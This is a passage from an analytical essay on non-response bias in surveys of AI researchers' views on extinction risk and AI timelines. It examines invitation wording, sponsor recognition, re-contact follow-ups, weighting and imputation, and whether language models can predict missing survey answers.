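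The disguise was imperfect because the emails named some of the team and their affiliations, including AI Impacts and the University of Oxford, and linked to earlier surveys in the series. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that recipients could have learned more this way, and that this was becoming more likely as the surveys attracted publicity and more researchers had taken one. AI Impacts replies that the linked pages do not emphasise extinction. That is a fair answer about the links, but researchers could also have learned about the earlier results from news coverage.

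Even an invitation that disguises a survey's focus reveals part of its topic. An invitation about "the future of AI progress" may appeal to people who enjoy speculating about advanced AI and bore people who consider such forecasts worthless. As a result, enthusiasts and worriers might both be overrepresented, which would make it hard to predict the direction of any bias in the risk figures.

AI Impacts also cites the completion rate of its 2023 survey, in which 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end. It reasons that if many researchers disliked questions about extinction enough to avoid the survey, many others would have quit when they reached those questions, and few did.

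Drop-outs barely affected the 2023 results. AI Impacts considers a scenario in which the least worried 5% of respondents left before the end and the least worried 5% of the remainder skipped the later extinction question. In that scenario, the medians would still be 5%.

It is much weaker evidence about people who never started. Only 3,270 of the 18,459 researchers with working email addresses opened the questionnaire, and the other 15,189 make up 97% of the non-respondents. Those who started had already decided that the survey was worth their time. By the later questions they had also spent most of the 16 minutes, and the reward for taking part was $50, so even someone who found a question absurd had good reason to continue.

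How much the low drop-out rate can tell us about non-respondents depends on how well the invitation hid the topic. If it hid the topic well, the people who started the survey included some who would mind questions about extinction and some who would not, and the low drop-out rate suggests that few minded enough to leave. But if many recipients recognised the survey, those who objected most had already deleted the email, so we would expect few of the people who started to drop out. AI Impacts therefore cannot use the drop-out rate as independent evidence that few people recognised the survey and refused.

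The completion rate was also much lower in the previous round, in 2022, when only 73% of respondents finished. Of the 738 respondents, 559 answered the question about the long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence, and 48% of those gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. If everyone who did not answer would have given less than 10%, the share among all 738 would have been about 36% (0.48 × 559 ÷ 738). The published share for 2023 was 38%, so the apparent fall in concern from 48% could in principle be due entirely to unworried people dropping out in 2022, although nothing shows that it was.

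#### Recognition of the sponsor

AI Impacts has links to people who work on reducing existential risk from AI, which could have influenced whether recipients who recognised the name answered. During the 2022 round, Katja Grace varied the logos and affiliations on the invitations, using combinations of Oxford, its Future of Humanity Institute, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, a group known for warning about AI risk) and AI Impacts, or none. AI Impacts reports that all the logo combinations had response rates of 8–9% at that stage, before reminders raised the overall rate to about 17%. Response rates varied more between affiliations, but Grace could make sense of the differences only as chance.

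Grace says this was "not a careful scientific experiment". She was trying to raise the response rate, so she sent small batches one after another, changed other parts of the invitation, and concentrated on the versions that seemed promising. Real differences can be hard to detect in small batches. If 200 people had received each version, for example, chance alone could easily have moved a rate of 8.5% up or down by 4 points.

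Leverage-salience theory implies that a logo can change who answers a survey without changing how many do. Suppose 20 worried researchers reply because they see the MIRI logo, and 20 sceptics decline because of it. The response rate stays the same, but the answers become more pessimistic. To detect this, AI Impacts would have to compare the risk estimates of people who saw different logos, not just their response rates.

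Other evidence counts against the idea that fans of AI Impacts drove up the results. In 2016, when most researchers barely knew its name, the survey had a higher response rate and the same 5% median for an extremely bad outcome. Recognition should also be strongest among researchers educated in the United States, yet the median on the extinction questions was 5% for respondents who had studied in North America and 10% for those who had studied in Asia. These regional groups may differ in other ways, but if fans were driving up the results, one would expect the North American median to be higher than the Asian one.

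#### Respondents with little interest in the topic

People whose work is reducing existential risk from AI probably answer more often. AI Impacts says they are often enthusiastic about the survey, and a few wrote to check that colleagues interested in safety had received an invitation. But there cannot be many of them among the respondents, because only 10.3% said they had given "a great deal" of thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, an answer the questionnaire illustrated with "This has been a particular interest of mine".

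Removing all the enthusiasts, who made up 10.3% of respondents, would not overturn the main results. Even if all of them were among the 58% of respondents who gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad long-run outcome, that share would fall only to (58 − 10.3) ÷ 89.7, or 53%, so the median would still be at least 5%. On the general extinction question, the share who gave at least a 10% chance would fall from 47% to no less than 41%.

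AI Impacts makes a similar argument from the other end of the scale. It looked only at respondents who had thought about the subject "a little" or "very little", meaning that at most it had come up in conversation a few times. Their median on the extinction questions was also 5%. People who have hardly thought about AI risk are unlikely to take a survey in order to warn the world about it, so this is good evidence that committed worriers did not create the 5% figure. (Respondents who had thought about it "a lot" or "a great deal" had a median of 9%. A table in Grace and colleagues' paper also says that 71% of this group gave more than a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, but this must be an error, because another table gives the group a median of 5% on the same question.)

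The result is much weaker evidence about refusal by sceptics. Among researchers who have barely thought about AI risk, those who find the idea vaguely plausible may answer the survey while those who find it silly decline. AI Impacts would then have answers only from those who find it plausible, so the 5% median among people with little interest may be too high for the same reason as the median for everyone. The response rate among people with little interest can't be calculated, because nobody knows how much thought the non-respondents had given the subject. That low-interest group also excludes sceptics who rejected AI risk after thinking about it at length, as Thomas Dietterich may have done before declining his survey.

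AI Impacts also says that few people decline because of their opinions, but it bases this on a handful of known cases and a very small informal poll.

### How strong the effect would have to be

When AI Impacts posted the 2023 survey results on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2024, a commenter called lilly argued that the response rate made the results unreliable. Lilly wrote that many AI researchers do not seem worried about risk, so they may not have opened the survey and would have answered differently from those who did. Lilly added that several leading medical journals refuse surveys with response rates below about 60%. Lilly also suggested that respondents were probably younger, worse paid and more familiar with the earlier surveys than non-respondents.

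Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, asked lilly how large the bias might be. Roughly 40% of respondents had given at least a 10% chance of extinction or something similarly bad. He estimated that the true share would be about 20% if worried researchers were three times as likely to answer as the rest. He considered a threefold effect implausible and said that even a twofold effect would surprise him, because the invitation described a survey about progress in AI and gave people no obvious reason to base their decision to answer on their views on risk.

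The exact figures follow from a short formula. Let *t* be the true share of worried researchers, *s* the share among respondents, and *k* the number of times more likely a worried researcher is to answer than anyone else. Each worried researcher then counts *k* times as much in the results as an unworried one, so

*s* / (1 − *s*) = *k* × *t* / (1 − *t*)

Solving for *t* gives

*t* = *s* / (*s* + *k*(1 − *s*))

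With *s* = 0.4 and *k* = 3, the true share is 0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 1.8), or 18%, a little below Christiano's rounded figure. The table applies the formula to his example and to two results from the 2023 survey. The last column gives the result if unworried people are more likely to respond.

| Share among respondents | Worried 3 times as likely to answer | 2 times | 1.5 times | Unworried 1.5 times as likely |
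|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano's example: 40% | 18% | 25% | 31% | 50% |
| At least a 10% chance, general extinction question: 47% | 23% | 31% | 37% | 57% |
| At least a 5% chance, question on long-run effects: 58% | 32% | 41% | 48% | 67% |

Christiano thought a ratio of about 1.5 in either direction was a reasonable guess, because that was the largest difference in response between groups such as academics and industry researchers. On his figures, the true share could be between about 30% and 50%. He concluded that this did not seriously undermine the survey's main message. He is right about the claim that many researchers see a substantial risk, because even at a ratio of 3, almost a fifth of researchers in his example would give at least a 10% chance of catastrophe.

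The 5% median is more fragile. As the last row of the table shows, a ratio of 1.5 would reduce the share who gave at least 5% to 48%, which puts the median below 5%. The share falls to half at a ratio of about 1.4. With an overall response rate of 15%, that means 17.4% of the more worried researchers answered and 12.6% of the others did. Such a small difference could go undetected in both the completion rate and the comparison of logos. It would also be compatible with the finding that only a tenth of respondents had a particular interest in the subject, because a mild tendency among thousands of people could produce it without any activists.

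Christiano's comparison of academics and industry researchers is a loose guide to whether a ratio of 1.4 is plausible, since the survey is not about where people work. He also referred to the "piranha problem", the argument that many different factors cannot all have large effects on the same outcome. This is a good reason to doubt ratios of 2 or 3, but only a weak reason to doubt a ratio of 1.4.

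The Finnish health surveys are a closer comparison, because researchers could estimate how smoking, which the surveys asked about, affected participation. In 2012, 23.2% of the men who attended the examination smoked daily, and the estimates for all men ranged from 25.6% to 28.5%, depending on the method. By the same formula, non-smoking men were between 1.1 and 1.3 times as likely to attend as smokers. If worry about AI had an effect of that size, between 51% and 55% of all the invited researchers would give at least a 5% chance, so the median would still be at least 5%, though only narrowly. But 58% of the people invited in Finland took part. When most people answer, one group cannot be many times more likely to answer than another, whereas a response rate of 15% allows much larger ratios.

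Neither side had direct evidence about non-respondents. Lilly's belief that most researchers are unconcerned came from conversations with two computer science professors, and Christiano said his impressions of academic opinion matched the survey. The rule about medical journals does not settle whether the survey was biased, because a low response rate shows only that a large bias is possible.

Christiano also argued that bias matters less for comparisons between questions or between years. That is true if the same kinds of people answer each time. The completion rate rose from 73% in 2022 to 95% in 2023, so comparisons between those years may be less reliable, at least for questions near the end of the survey.

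Lilly proposed inviting a random sample of about 4,000 researchers and offering each $100. If 30% answered, the payments would total $120,000, less than the $138,000 lilly estimated for the 2023 survey. Christiano agreed that a smaller sample with higher pay could be a good way to measure the bias. Grace replied that she had tried offering $100 the year before and "if anything it lowered the response rate", which lilly found hard to believe.

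Offering researchers $50 substantially raised the response rate in a pilot for the main 2023 survey. Grace and colleagues offered the money to about 1,000 researchers and nothing to another group of the same size, then extended the offer to everyone because of the result. If payment makes interest in the topic matter less to whether people respond, as Groves, Presser and Dipko predicted, people in the unpaid group who answered before they were offered money should have had stronger views than those in the paid group. Comparing the two sets of answers would test this cheaply, although groups of this size could reveal only a large difference. AI Impacts has since written that it could do more to estimate the bias, for example by paying some respondents much more than $50 and measuring the effect.

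## Follow-ups already tried with AI researchers who did not answer

Of the survey teams described so far, only Müller and Bostrom have re-contacted a random selection of non-respondents and published the results. They got three answers. AI Impacts has sent reminders, varied the payment and asked people why they declined, but it has not published answers from a separate re-contact round.

### Three answers from 28 people

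Müller and Bostrom worried that people who think human-level AI is unlikely, or a confused idea, would ignore their survey. Their invitation asked for a reply "even (or especially) if you think this exercise is futile or misguided", and they sent up to two reminders. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and long-standing critic of AI research who had given a keynote at their conference on the philosophy of AI, still declined, writing "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire."

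To find out whether other non-respondents thought like Dreyfus, they picked 28 at random, 11 from the philosophy conference and 17 from the 100 most cited authors, about a quarter of the non-respondents in each group. They pressed them by personal email, explaining that a reply would help in understanding the bias. One person from the conference and two of the most cited authors answered.

The published comparison covers only one question, which asked by what year there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of machines that can do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. Müller and Bostrom give the differences between the new answers and each group's earlier ones. Adding those differences to the groups' earlier averages gives the years for the new answers.

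| | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy conference, median | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| Philosophy conference, mean | 2043 | 2092 | 2247 |
| The one new answer | 2031 | 2083 or 2103 | 2245 or 2249 |
| Most cited authors, median | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| Most cited authors, mean | 2034 | 2072 | 2168 |
| Average of the two new answers | 2015 | 2025 | 2030 |

Two cells contain two years because the published differences are inconsistent. A single person's answer should be the same whether it is calculated from the group's mean or its median. For the 50% chance, the mean gives 2083 and the median gives 2103, so one of the differences is probably a misprint.

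The person from the conference expected these machines later than the group's median but earlier than its mean, which a few very late answers had pulled up. The two most cited authors expected them much earlier than their colleagues. Müller and Bostrom found no support for the worry that non-respondents expect them later, but warn that "the very small sample forbids confident judgment".

The warning deserves more weight than the conclusion, because two early answers are compatible with a large majority of non-respondents expecting later dates. If 70% of the non-respondents among the most cited authors expected a later date than the group's median, two people picked at random would still both give earlier dates 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3). The share expecting later dates would have to exceed about 78% before that result became rarer than one in 20.

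Even that calculation is too generous, because it treats the two authors who answered as randomly chosen. Müller and Bostrom chose the 17 at random, but 15 of them did not answer. If all 15 expected later dates, 88% of the sample would expect later dates. The two who answered put a 90% chance on human-level machines by about 2030, some 40 years before their group's median. Perhaps personal pressure works best on people who already find the subject exciting. The Finnish re-contact letter spared people a visit to a clinic, but the personal emails left the questionnaire unchanged, so everything Dreyfus had objected to remained.

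The comparison could also have missed the firmest sceptics, because Müller and Bostrom left out of the averages anyone who ticked "never" instead of giving a year. For the 90% chance, 16.5% of respondents did so. They also do not report what the three people said about the chance of an existential catastrophe, so the follow-up provides no estimate of *B*, the non-respondents' average, for any risk figure.

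The yield of 11% (three out of 28) was not bad compared with 14% for the Finnish letter of 2012, but the follow-up approached too few people. Estimating a percentage to within 10 points takes roughly 100 answers, which at this yield means writing to about 900 non-respondents, and the whole survey had only about 380. The 2023 AI Impacts survey had 15,681 non-respondents with working email addresses, so an 11% yield would bring in about 1,700 answers, although a mass mailing might well do worse than personal emails to 28 people.

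### Reminders and payments

People who answer after a reminder are late respondents, not re-contact respondents, because reminders are part of the first round. They are still useful because they ignored at least one request. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) contacted about 4,271 researchers, of whom 738 responded. When AI Impacts tried out different logos, 8–9% of those contacted answered before any reminder. If that rate held for everyone contacted, roughly 340 to 385 people answered before a reminder, and about half of all respondents answered only after one.

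An analyst could compare early and late respondents. If the late respondents gave lower risk estimates, that would suggest that people who never answered would have given even lower ones. This inference assumes a "continuum of resistance", in which late respondents resemble non-respondents more than early respondents do. The reports on the surveys by Müller and Bostrom, Zhang and colleagues, and AI Impacts do not include this comparison, although Grace and colleagues checked the 2023 AI Impacts survey for bias in several other ways.

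This is a missed opportunity, because comparing early and late respondents needs no new data collection, only a record of when each person answered. The comparison would also be fairly precise. In 2023, 2,704 people answered the question about the long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence. If half of them answered after a reminder, the margin of error on the difference between the two groups would be about 4 percentage points. That would make it easy to detect a difference of about 9 points, which is the gap between respondents and non-respondents that would be enough to push the median below 5%. The 2022 round, with 559 answers to the same question, would give a margin of about 8 points.

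Finding no difference between early and late respondents would be less reassuring, particularly for 2023. Grace and colleagues sent most of their invitations on 15 October, sent reminders on the 17th, 20th, 22nd and 23rd, and closed the survey on the 24th, so the latest respondents were only nine days behind the earliest. Many of them may just have been busy that week, which makes them a poor guide to people who chose on principle not to answer any of the five emails.

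A larger payment might reach more reluctant people, but there is little evidence on this. Grace commented under AI Impacts' forum post that $100 had not helped, but she gave no response rates or group sizes. The trial was probably part of the 2022 round, since the paper on the 2023 round mentions only $50. Lilly asked whether the drop was statistically significant, and the thread contains no reply.

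A team would need about 900 people in each group to reliably detect a rise in the response rate from 15% to 20%. If Grace tested the $100 offer in batches as small as those for the logos, the test could easily have missed a useful increase. The $100 result also fits poorly with the 2023 pilot, in which $50 clearly helped.

That pilot was almost an accidental re-contact round, because Grace and colleagues later offered the $50 to the unpaid group as well. Anyone in this group who replied only after that offer resembles a re-contact respondent more closely than anyone else in the AI Impacts surveys does. There can't be many of them, since a 15% response rate would mean about 150 replies from the whole group, and the paper does not report their answers separately.

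### Asking people why they declined

In 2024, AI Impacts added a link to its emails that let people quickly say why they did not want to take the survey. Only 12 of the tens of thousands of people invited used it. Two of the 12 said that one of their motives was to prevent consequences they expected from this kind of research, namely campaigns to slow AI progress and "long-term" risks getting attention at the expense of "systemic problems".

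Both objections sound like they came from people who worry less about extinction than the typical respondent, as do the refusals from Dreyfus and Thomas Dietterich. This is some evidence of the direction of the bias, but very little of its size. Even if the 12 had been a random sample, two out of 12 would be compatible with a true share anywhere from 2% to 48%. They weren't, because people who deleted the email unread never saw the link, and people with a grievance had more reason to click it.

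AI Impacts thinks the poll suggests that about 10% of non-respondents could have declined because of their opinions. It considers even that unlikely and says the effect on the results would be small. If 10% of the 85% who did not respond in 2023 had declined for this reason, they would make up 8.5% of the frame. Suppose none of them would have given at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome, and everyone else matched the respondents, 58% of whom did. The share for the whole frame would then be 0.915 × 58 = 53%, so the median would still be at least 5%.

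With the poll's actual proportion, two in 12, the refusers would make up about 14% of the frame. The share would fall from 58% to just under 50% (0.858 × 58), and the median would fall below 5%. So the effect is small if AI Impacts' rounded figure is right, but the poll is also consistent with a figure that would change the best-known result.

Other reasons for not answering, such as lack of time, may also hide a difference in views. Imagine 1,000 worried and 1,000 unworried researchers who are equally busy. Worried researchers take the survey if they have 20 minutes free that week, while unworried ones take it only if they have an hour. If 20% of each group have at least 20 minutes and 10% have at least an hour, 200 worried and 100 unworried researchers will answer. Worried researchers are then half of the population but two thirds of the respondents, even though all 1,700 people who did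 not answer could truthfully say they had no time.

A tally of reasons would therefore not reveal bias, however many people answered. The link would have been more informative if it had also asked for an opinion. Someone who won't spend 16 minutes on a survey may still give one number for the chance of an extremely bad outcome, and a few hundred such numbers would be better evidence about *B* than any list of reasons.

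### Re-contacting people who had already answered

Zhang and colleagues also describe re-contacting people for their 2019 survey, but these people had answered an earlier survey. Besides surveying a new sample, they wrote to all 352 people who had answered the 2016 survey by Grace and colleagues. Of these, 84 replied (24%), and the team could match 49 of them to their earlier answers. In 2016, the combined forecast of those 49 gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2062. In 2019, the date for a 50% chance was 2076, but the change was not statistically significant in so small a group.

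A panel like this measures whether people have changed their minds. It cannot correct the 2016 results for people who did not respond, because everyone in it had answered in 2016. The same limit applies to a panel that AI Impacts ran alongside its 2022 survey. It contacted everyone who had completed either the 2016 survey or Zhang and colleagues' survey, and repeated the questions they had seen before.

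Unlike the other follow-ups, panels let analysts test directly whether people with certain views are more likely to stop answering. When someone who answered in 2016 ignores the 2019 invitation, her earlier opinions are still on file.

The published figures allow a rough version of this test for timelines. In 2016, the forecast for high-level machine intelligence was 2062 among the 49 matched people who came back and 2058 among all respondents, calculated the same way. With only 49 people, that four-year difference could easily be chance. Where people studied may also explain some of it. Zhang and colleagues found that 14% of those who replied in 2019 had an undergraduate degree from Asia, compared with 29% of those who did not reply, and researchers educated in Asia tend to give earlier dates.

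The 2016 survey also asked about extremely bad outcomes, so the same records could show whether worried researchers were more likely to answer again than unworried ones. Zhang and colleagues compared those who answered again with those who did not, but only on background characteristics. Comparing the two groups' risk estimates would replace some of the guesswork about how strongly opinion affects participation with a measurement, though it would still leave out anyone who has never answered such a survey.

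## Filling in missing answers from publication records and other background data

Follow-ups have brought in very few answers from AI researchers who ignored the first round, so for now analysts must correct these surveys mainly with background data, which is plentiful. AI Impacts builds its list of people to survey from published papers, so it knows where each person published and on what topics. Citation databases and personal web pages add citation counts, the year someone started a PhD, the country of their first degree and their employer, and usually allow a guess at gender. Some people have also answered an earlier survey, and analysts can check whether someone signed a public letter about AI.

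Analysts can use publication records and other background data to weight the answers they have or to impute the missing ones. Weighting makes a respondent count for more if people like her rarely answered. Imputation fills in an answer for each non-respondent from the answers of similar respondents. Both methods require answers to be missing at random (MAR), which means that among people with the same background data, opinions are unrelated to whether someone answered. The data collected so far are far from meeting this condition because they hardly predict opinions.

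### How respondents and non-respondents differ

For the 2016 round, Grace and colleagues looked up 406 respondents and a random sample of 399 non-respondents. Elsewhere in the paper they count only 352 respondents, and they do not explain the difference. Zhang and colleagues compared their 2019 respondents with a random sample of 446 non-respondents. Both teams also tested which traits predicted when respondents expected human-level or high-level machine intelligence.

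| Survey | Trait | Respondents | Non-respondents | Predicted forecasts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Women | 5% | 10% | No |
| 2016 | Mean citations | 2,740 | 4,528 | No |
| 2016 | Mean years since starting PhD | 8.6 | 11.1 | No |
| 2016 | First degree in Asia | 31% | 34% | Yes |
| 2019 | Works in academia | 80% | 68% | No |
| 2019 | Mean h-index | 14.4 | 19.7 | Not tested, but citations did not |
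| 2019 | First degree in Asia | 39% | 43% | Yes |

(A researcher with an h-index of 15 has 15 papers with at least 15 citations each.)

The traits that differed between respondents and non-respondents did not predict forecasts. Region did predict forecasts, but it differed little between the two groups. In the 2016 survey, respondents with a first degree from Asia gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving within 30 years, while those with one from North America gave it a 50% chance within 74 years. The share of people from Asia differed by only four percentage points between respondents and non-respondents, which could easily be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues warn that their regional result would not be statistically significant after correcting for the number of traits they tested, but it is probably real, since the 2016 and 2023 surveys also found it.

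In the 2016 survey, the average non-respondent had 65% more citations than the average respondent. Grace and colleagues called the differences between the two groups small, which understates the gap in citations. The gap does little harm to the timeline results because citations did not predict timelines, but it could matter for a question on which highly cited researchers disagree with the rest.

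For 2023, Grace and colleagues looked up 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. People working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. AI Impacts says in its FAQ that women took part at around 66% of the base rate, but that figure is slightly too low because the base rate covers everyone invited, including the 15% who responded. The right figure is 0.66 ÷ (0.15 × 0.66 + 0.85), or about 70%.

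Women generally expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad. Response rates differed most between industry and academia, but on the most quoted question, the chance of extinction, both groups had a median of 5%. Publication venue is the only trait the team knows for everyone without looking anything up, but it doesn't help fill in missing answers either. Respondents from the two original conferences and those from the four venues added in 2023 differed by only a quarter of a year in when they expected high-level machine intelligence.

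### Why weighting changes so little

Suppose a group makes up a share *q* of the respondents and a share *f* of everyone invited, and its average answer is *d* points above everyone else's. Weighting the group up to its true share changes the overall average by

(*f* − *q*) × *d*

The change is zero if the group answered as often as everyone else (so *f* equals *q*) or holds the same views as everyone else (so *d* is zero). A trait can therefore remove bias only if it predicts both who answers and what they say.

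Region is the best candidate in the 2023 data. About 39% of respondents whose region is known took their first degree in Asia. Since such people answered at 84% of the base rate, they should make up about 46% of the frame. Grace and colleagues do not publish the share in each region who gave at least a 10% chance of extinction, but 55% in Asia and 42% elsewhere would fit both the regional medians (10% and 5%) and the overall figure of 47%. Weighting then gives

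0.46 × 55 + 0.54 × 42 = 48%

The weighting raises the estimate by one point. It would also bring the expected date of high-level machine intelligence forward by less than a year, because respondents from Asia expected it 11 years sooner and their share rises by about seven points. The form of the question affects the date far more, since respondents who named a year for a 50% chance put it 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away.

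Weighting by citations changes the estimate even less, because highly cited respondents were only one percentage point more likely than respondents overall to give at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome. If they were 30% of respondents, their lower response rate would make them about 43% of the sampling frame, and weighting them to that share would add a quarter of a point.

AI Impacts concludes from the regional figures that researchers in an unbiased survey would expect AI sooner and consider it riskier. That conclusion is fair if we consider only region. But suppose researchers who give at least a 10% chance of extinction were 1.5 times as likely to answer as the rest. Their true share would then be 37%, and weighting by region would move the estimate from 47% to 48%, further from the true share.

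Survey respondents who had thought more about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines did tend to give higher extinction estimates. For non-respondents, published papers may be a rough substitute for this measure, since someone who publishes on AI safety has presumably thought about the subject. Answers to an earlier survey would be better, but they exist only for people who responded to it.

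### A survey weighted back to everyone it invited

In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) weighted a much larger survey of researchers in other fields. They asked preprint authors in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science to rate AI-generated hypotheses based on their own papers. Of the 112,101 scientists they invited, 6,749 (6%) took part and 5,259 gave usable ratings.

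The team knew each invited scientist's field, publications per year, citations per year, years since first publication, and share of past papers that involved AI. Within each field, they used logistic regression to predict each scientist's probability of being in the final sample. Each respondent's weight is the overall rate of inclusion in the sample, about 4.7%, divided by their predicted probability. A respondent with a predicted probability of 2.35% counts as two people.

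Very large weights can let a few unusual people dominate the result. Bao and colleagues therefore treated any probability below 2% as 2%, which caps the weights at about 2.3 before a final rescaling. This cap means the weighting corrects too little for the people least likely to answer. For example, scientists with a 1% chance of answering would need a weight of 4.7 but get half of that.

The weighted results were almost the same as the unweighted ones, but this is weaker evidence against non-response bias than it seems. The team had already found no significant difference between respondents and non-respondents on any measured trait, so most of the weights must have been close to one. Such weights cannot change a result much, whatever the non-respondents think.

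Bao and colleagues state that their weights assume answers are missing at random (MAR), meaning that among people who match on the five background facts, whether someone responded is unrelated to what they would have answered. This would fail if, say, biologists who dislike AI-generated research ignored the survey, since none of the five facts measures that dislike. The closest proxy is the share of a person's past papers that involve AI, but among respondents it did not predict willingness to pursue the AI models' ideas. Weighting AI researchers by citations and seniority has the same weakness.

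### Imputing probabilities and dates

Multiple imputation, which the Finnish researchers used, can draw on many traits at once, but answers in AI surveys are harder to model than whether someone smokes.

Respondents probably favour round numbers, but a standard imputation model draws answers from a smooth bell curve. In 2023, 58% of respondents gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome and 38% gave at least 10%. Most of the 20% in between presumably wrote exactly 5%, and other answers probably cluster at 10% and 50%. The mean answer was 9%, so a bell curve centred there would put almost half of the imputed answers above 10%. With a standard deviation of 13 points, for example, the share would be 47%, and about a quarter of the imputed probabilities would be negative. With respondents weighted at 15% and imputed answers at 85%, the curve's wrong shape alone would raise the share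 for the whole frame from 38% to about 46% (0.15 × 38 + 0.85 × 47).

A better method is *predictive mean matching*. The software predicts an answer for each non-respondent, finds respondents with similar predictions, and copies the actual answer of one of them. The copied answers therefore keep the rounding and skew of real ones. But each 2023 respondent's answers would have to be copied to between five and six non-respondents on average. Copying also cannot produce a combination of background and opinion that is absent from the sample. If no senior sceptics responded, the method would fill in their answers from senior people who are not sceptics.

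Imputation methods also can't determine what respondents meant by a round number such as 5%, yet they copy that answer to thousands of non-respondents. AI Impacts discusses the concern that people unused to probabilities may say 5% when they mean something far smaller, perhaps 0.01%. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which members of the public gave estimates of AI risk nearly six orders of magnitude apart, depending on how the researchers asked, though they think AI researchers may be less easily swayed.

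Some respondents say that a milestone will never arrive. Grace and colleagues replaced "never" with the latest year that anyone else had given in 2022, and with 100 million years in 2023. Their published forecasts hardly depend on the number chosen, but an imputation model that uses average dates would depend on it heavily. Suppose 19 people in a group say 30 years and one says never, which is coded as 100 million years. Even averaging on a logarithmic scale, which shrinks large values, gives about 64 years.

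Very late dates distort the mean even when people do give a number. Of the people Zhang and colleagues later resurveyed, 27 had estimated in 2016 when high-level machine intelligence would be 90% likely. Their median estimate was 97 years away, and their mean was 11,315 years.

Imputing in two steps is safer, first whether the person would answer "never", and then a date if she would not. Zhang and colleagues point out that the curves they and AI Impacts fit to each person's forecast always reach 100% eventually, so the curves cannot represent someone who thinks there is a one in five chance that the machines never arrive.

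Each forecast consists of three linked numbers, such as the years by which an event has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening. In 2023, Grace and colleagues discarded 555 answers from 206 participants because the probability that the event had happened fell over time, which is impossible. Software that imputes the three numbers separately will create more impossible forecasts. Imputing the two parameters of each person's fitted curve instead avoids this.

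Nobody answered more than one of the three versions of the extinction question, so the data do not show directly how one person's answers to different versions are related. An analyst who imputes all three for everyone has to assume that relationship. The question about long-run effects is better suited to imputation because everyone received it. It has 2,704 answers to copy from, while two versions of the extinction question have fewer than 700 each.

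In the 2012 Finnish survey, 36% of people had still not answered after the re-contact letter. In the 2023 AI survey, 85% of answers are missing overall, and 93% are missing for the general extinction question. Because background data hardly predict opinions, the imputed answers will closely resemble the respondents' own, and the 18,459 completed records will give roughly the published result.

The background data also have gaps. Zhang and colleagues could not find the region of the first degree for 15% of the people they looked up, citations for 17%, or the graduation year for 21%. In 2016, region was missing for 12.5% of non-respondents and 8.4% of respondents, so people who leave few public traces may also be less likely to answer. Bao and colleagues avoided most of the manual work by taking career and citation data from OpenAlex, a publication database. Of the 100 author records they checked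 by hand, 96 were correct. But a publication database does not normally record where someone earned their first degree, the trait most clearly linked to forecasts.

### Predicting answers with language models

A language model could in principle predict a researcher's missing answer from everything she has written, which would use far more information than a citation count. Bao and colleagues partly tested this by comparing scientists' ratings of hypotheses with ratings by three AI models. Both tasks require the model to predict an expert's judgement on an uncertain matter, though rating a hypothesis in one's own field differs from judging the risk of extinction.

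The models' ratings of novelty, feasibility and the probability of being true correlated only weakly with the scientists' ratings on the same nine-point scale, with no correlation above 0.35. The models came closest on the probability of being true, the question most like a forecast. A correlation of 0.35 means the predictions account for about 12% of the variation in people's answers. Even after ideal rescaling, the typical error would be only about 6% smaller than from guessing the average for everyone.

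Bao and colleagues also gave the models a persona built from each scientist's own ideas, which is close to what an analyst would do with an AI researcher's papers. The persona helped in most settings but made no significant difference for the best of the three models. When predicting which of two hypotheses a scientist preferred, the models were right 53% to 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Their choices also changed when the researchers reworded the question without changing its meaning.

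A model that Bao and colleagues trained on the scientists' preferences did better than the untrained models, picking the right hypothesis in up to 69% of pairs. For comparison, independent reviewers of conference papers agreed on which of two papers was better 61% of the time. The three untrained models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

Weak predictions for individuals can still give a good average if their errors are independent, because those errors would almost cancel out over thousands of non-respondents. Errors that a model makes for everyone do not cancel, and Bao and colleagues found a large one. The models rated nearly every hypothesis in the upper middle of the scale, while scientists rated weak ideas harshly. Urging the models to use extreme scores barely widened the spread. Predictions of AI risk with the same fault would cluster around a moderate number and miss both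 the researchers who say zero and the minority whose very high answers pull the mean up to 16%.

Answers generated by AI models can't stand in for the missing survey answers either. The November experiment put the general extinction question to more than 200 AI models and got 10%, twice the researchers' median, and nothing suggests that the non-respondents would have given the same answer.

A more accurate model would still have the same problem as weighting, because it learns from people who answered. Bao and colleagues tested their model on other respondents. If sceptics with a certain publication record refuse surveys while believers with the same record take them, the model will predict that people with that record are believers, and tests on respondents' answers won't reveal the error. To find it, an analyst would need answers from people who had first declined.

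Language models are more reliable at the simpler task of sorting papers by topic. Bao and colleagues used a trained classifier to find papers that involve AI, and its labels matched those of a general-purpose language model on 98.8% of papers. An analyst could use similar software to identify which invited researchers have written about AI risk, then weight the survey responses by that.

### Public signatures in place of hospital records

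To use records as the Finnish surveys used hospital records, surveys of AI researchers would need a record that covers everyone in the sampling frame, including non-respondents, and is related to opinions about risk.

Signatures on public letters come close. Two widely signed letters, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* and the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, appeared in 2023 before that year's survey. A survey team could check which of the 18,459 invited researchers signed, then compare the share who signed among respondents and non-respondents. It could also repeat the Finnish test by hiding the non-respondents' signatures, imputing them from background data and comparing the imputed share with the actual one. None of the AI survey teams has reported trying this.

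The comparison would take little work and be fairly sensitive. Suppose 2% of the people invited, or about 370, had signed. If they answered as often as everyone else, about 55 of them would be among the respondents, and the number would rarely fall outside 42 to 69 by chance. If they were 1.4 times as likely to answer as everyone else, there would be about 77. For the true median for an extremely bad outcome to be below 5%, worried researchers would have to be roughly 1.4 times as likely to answer as unworried ones. The team would need to link signatures only to whether each person answered, not to the answers themselves.

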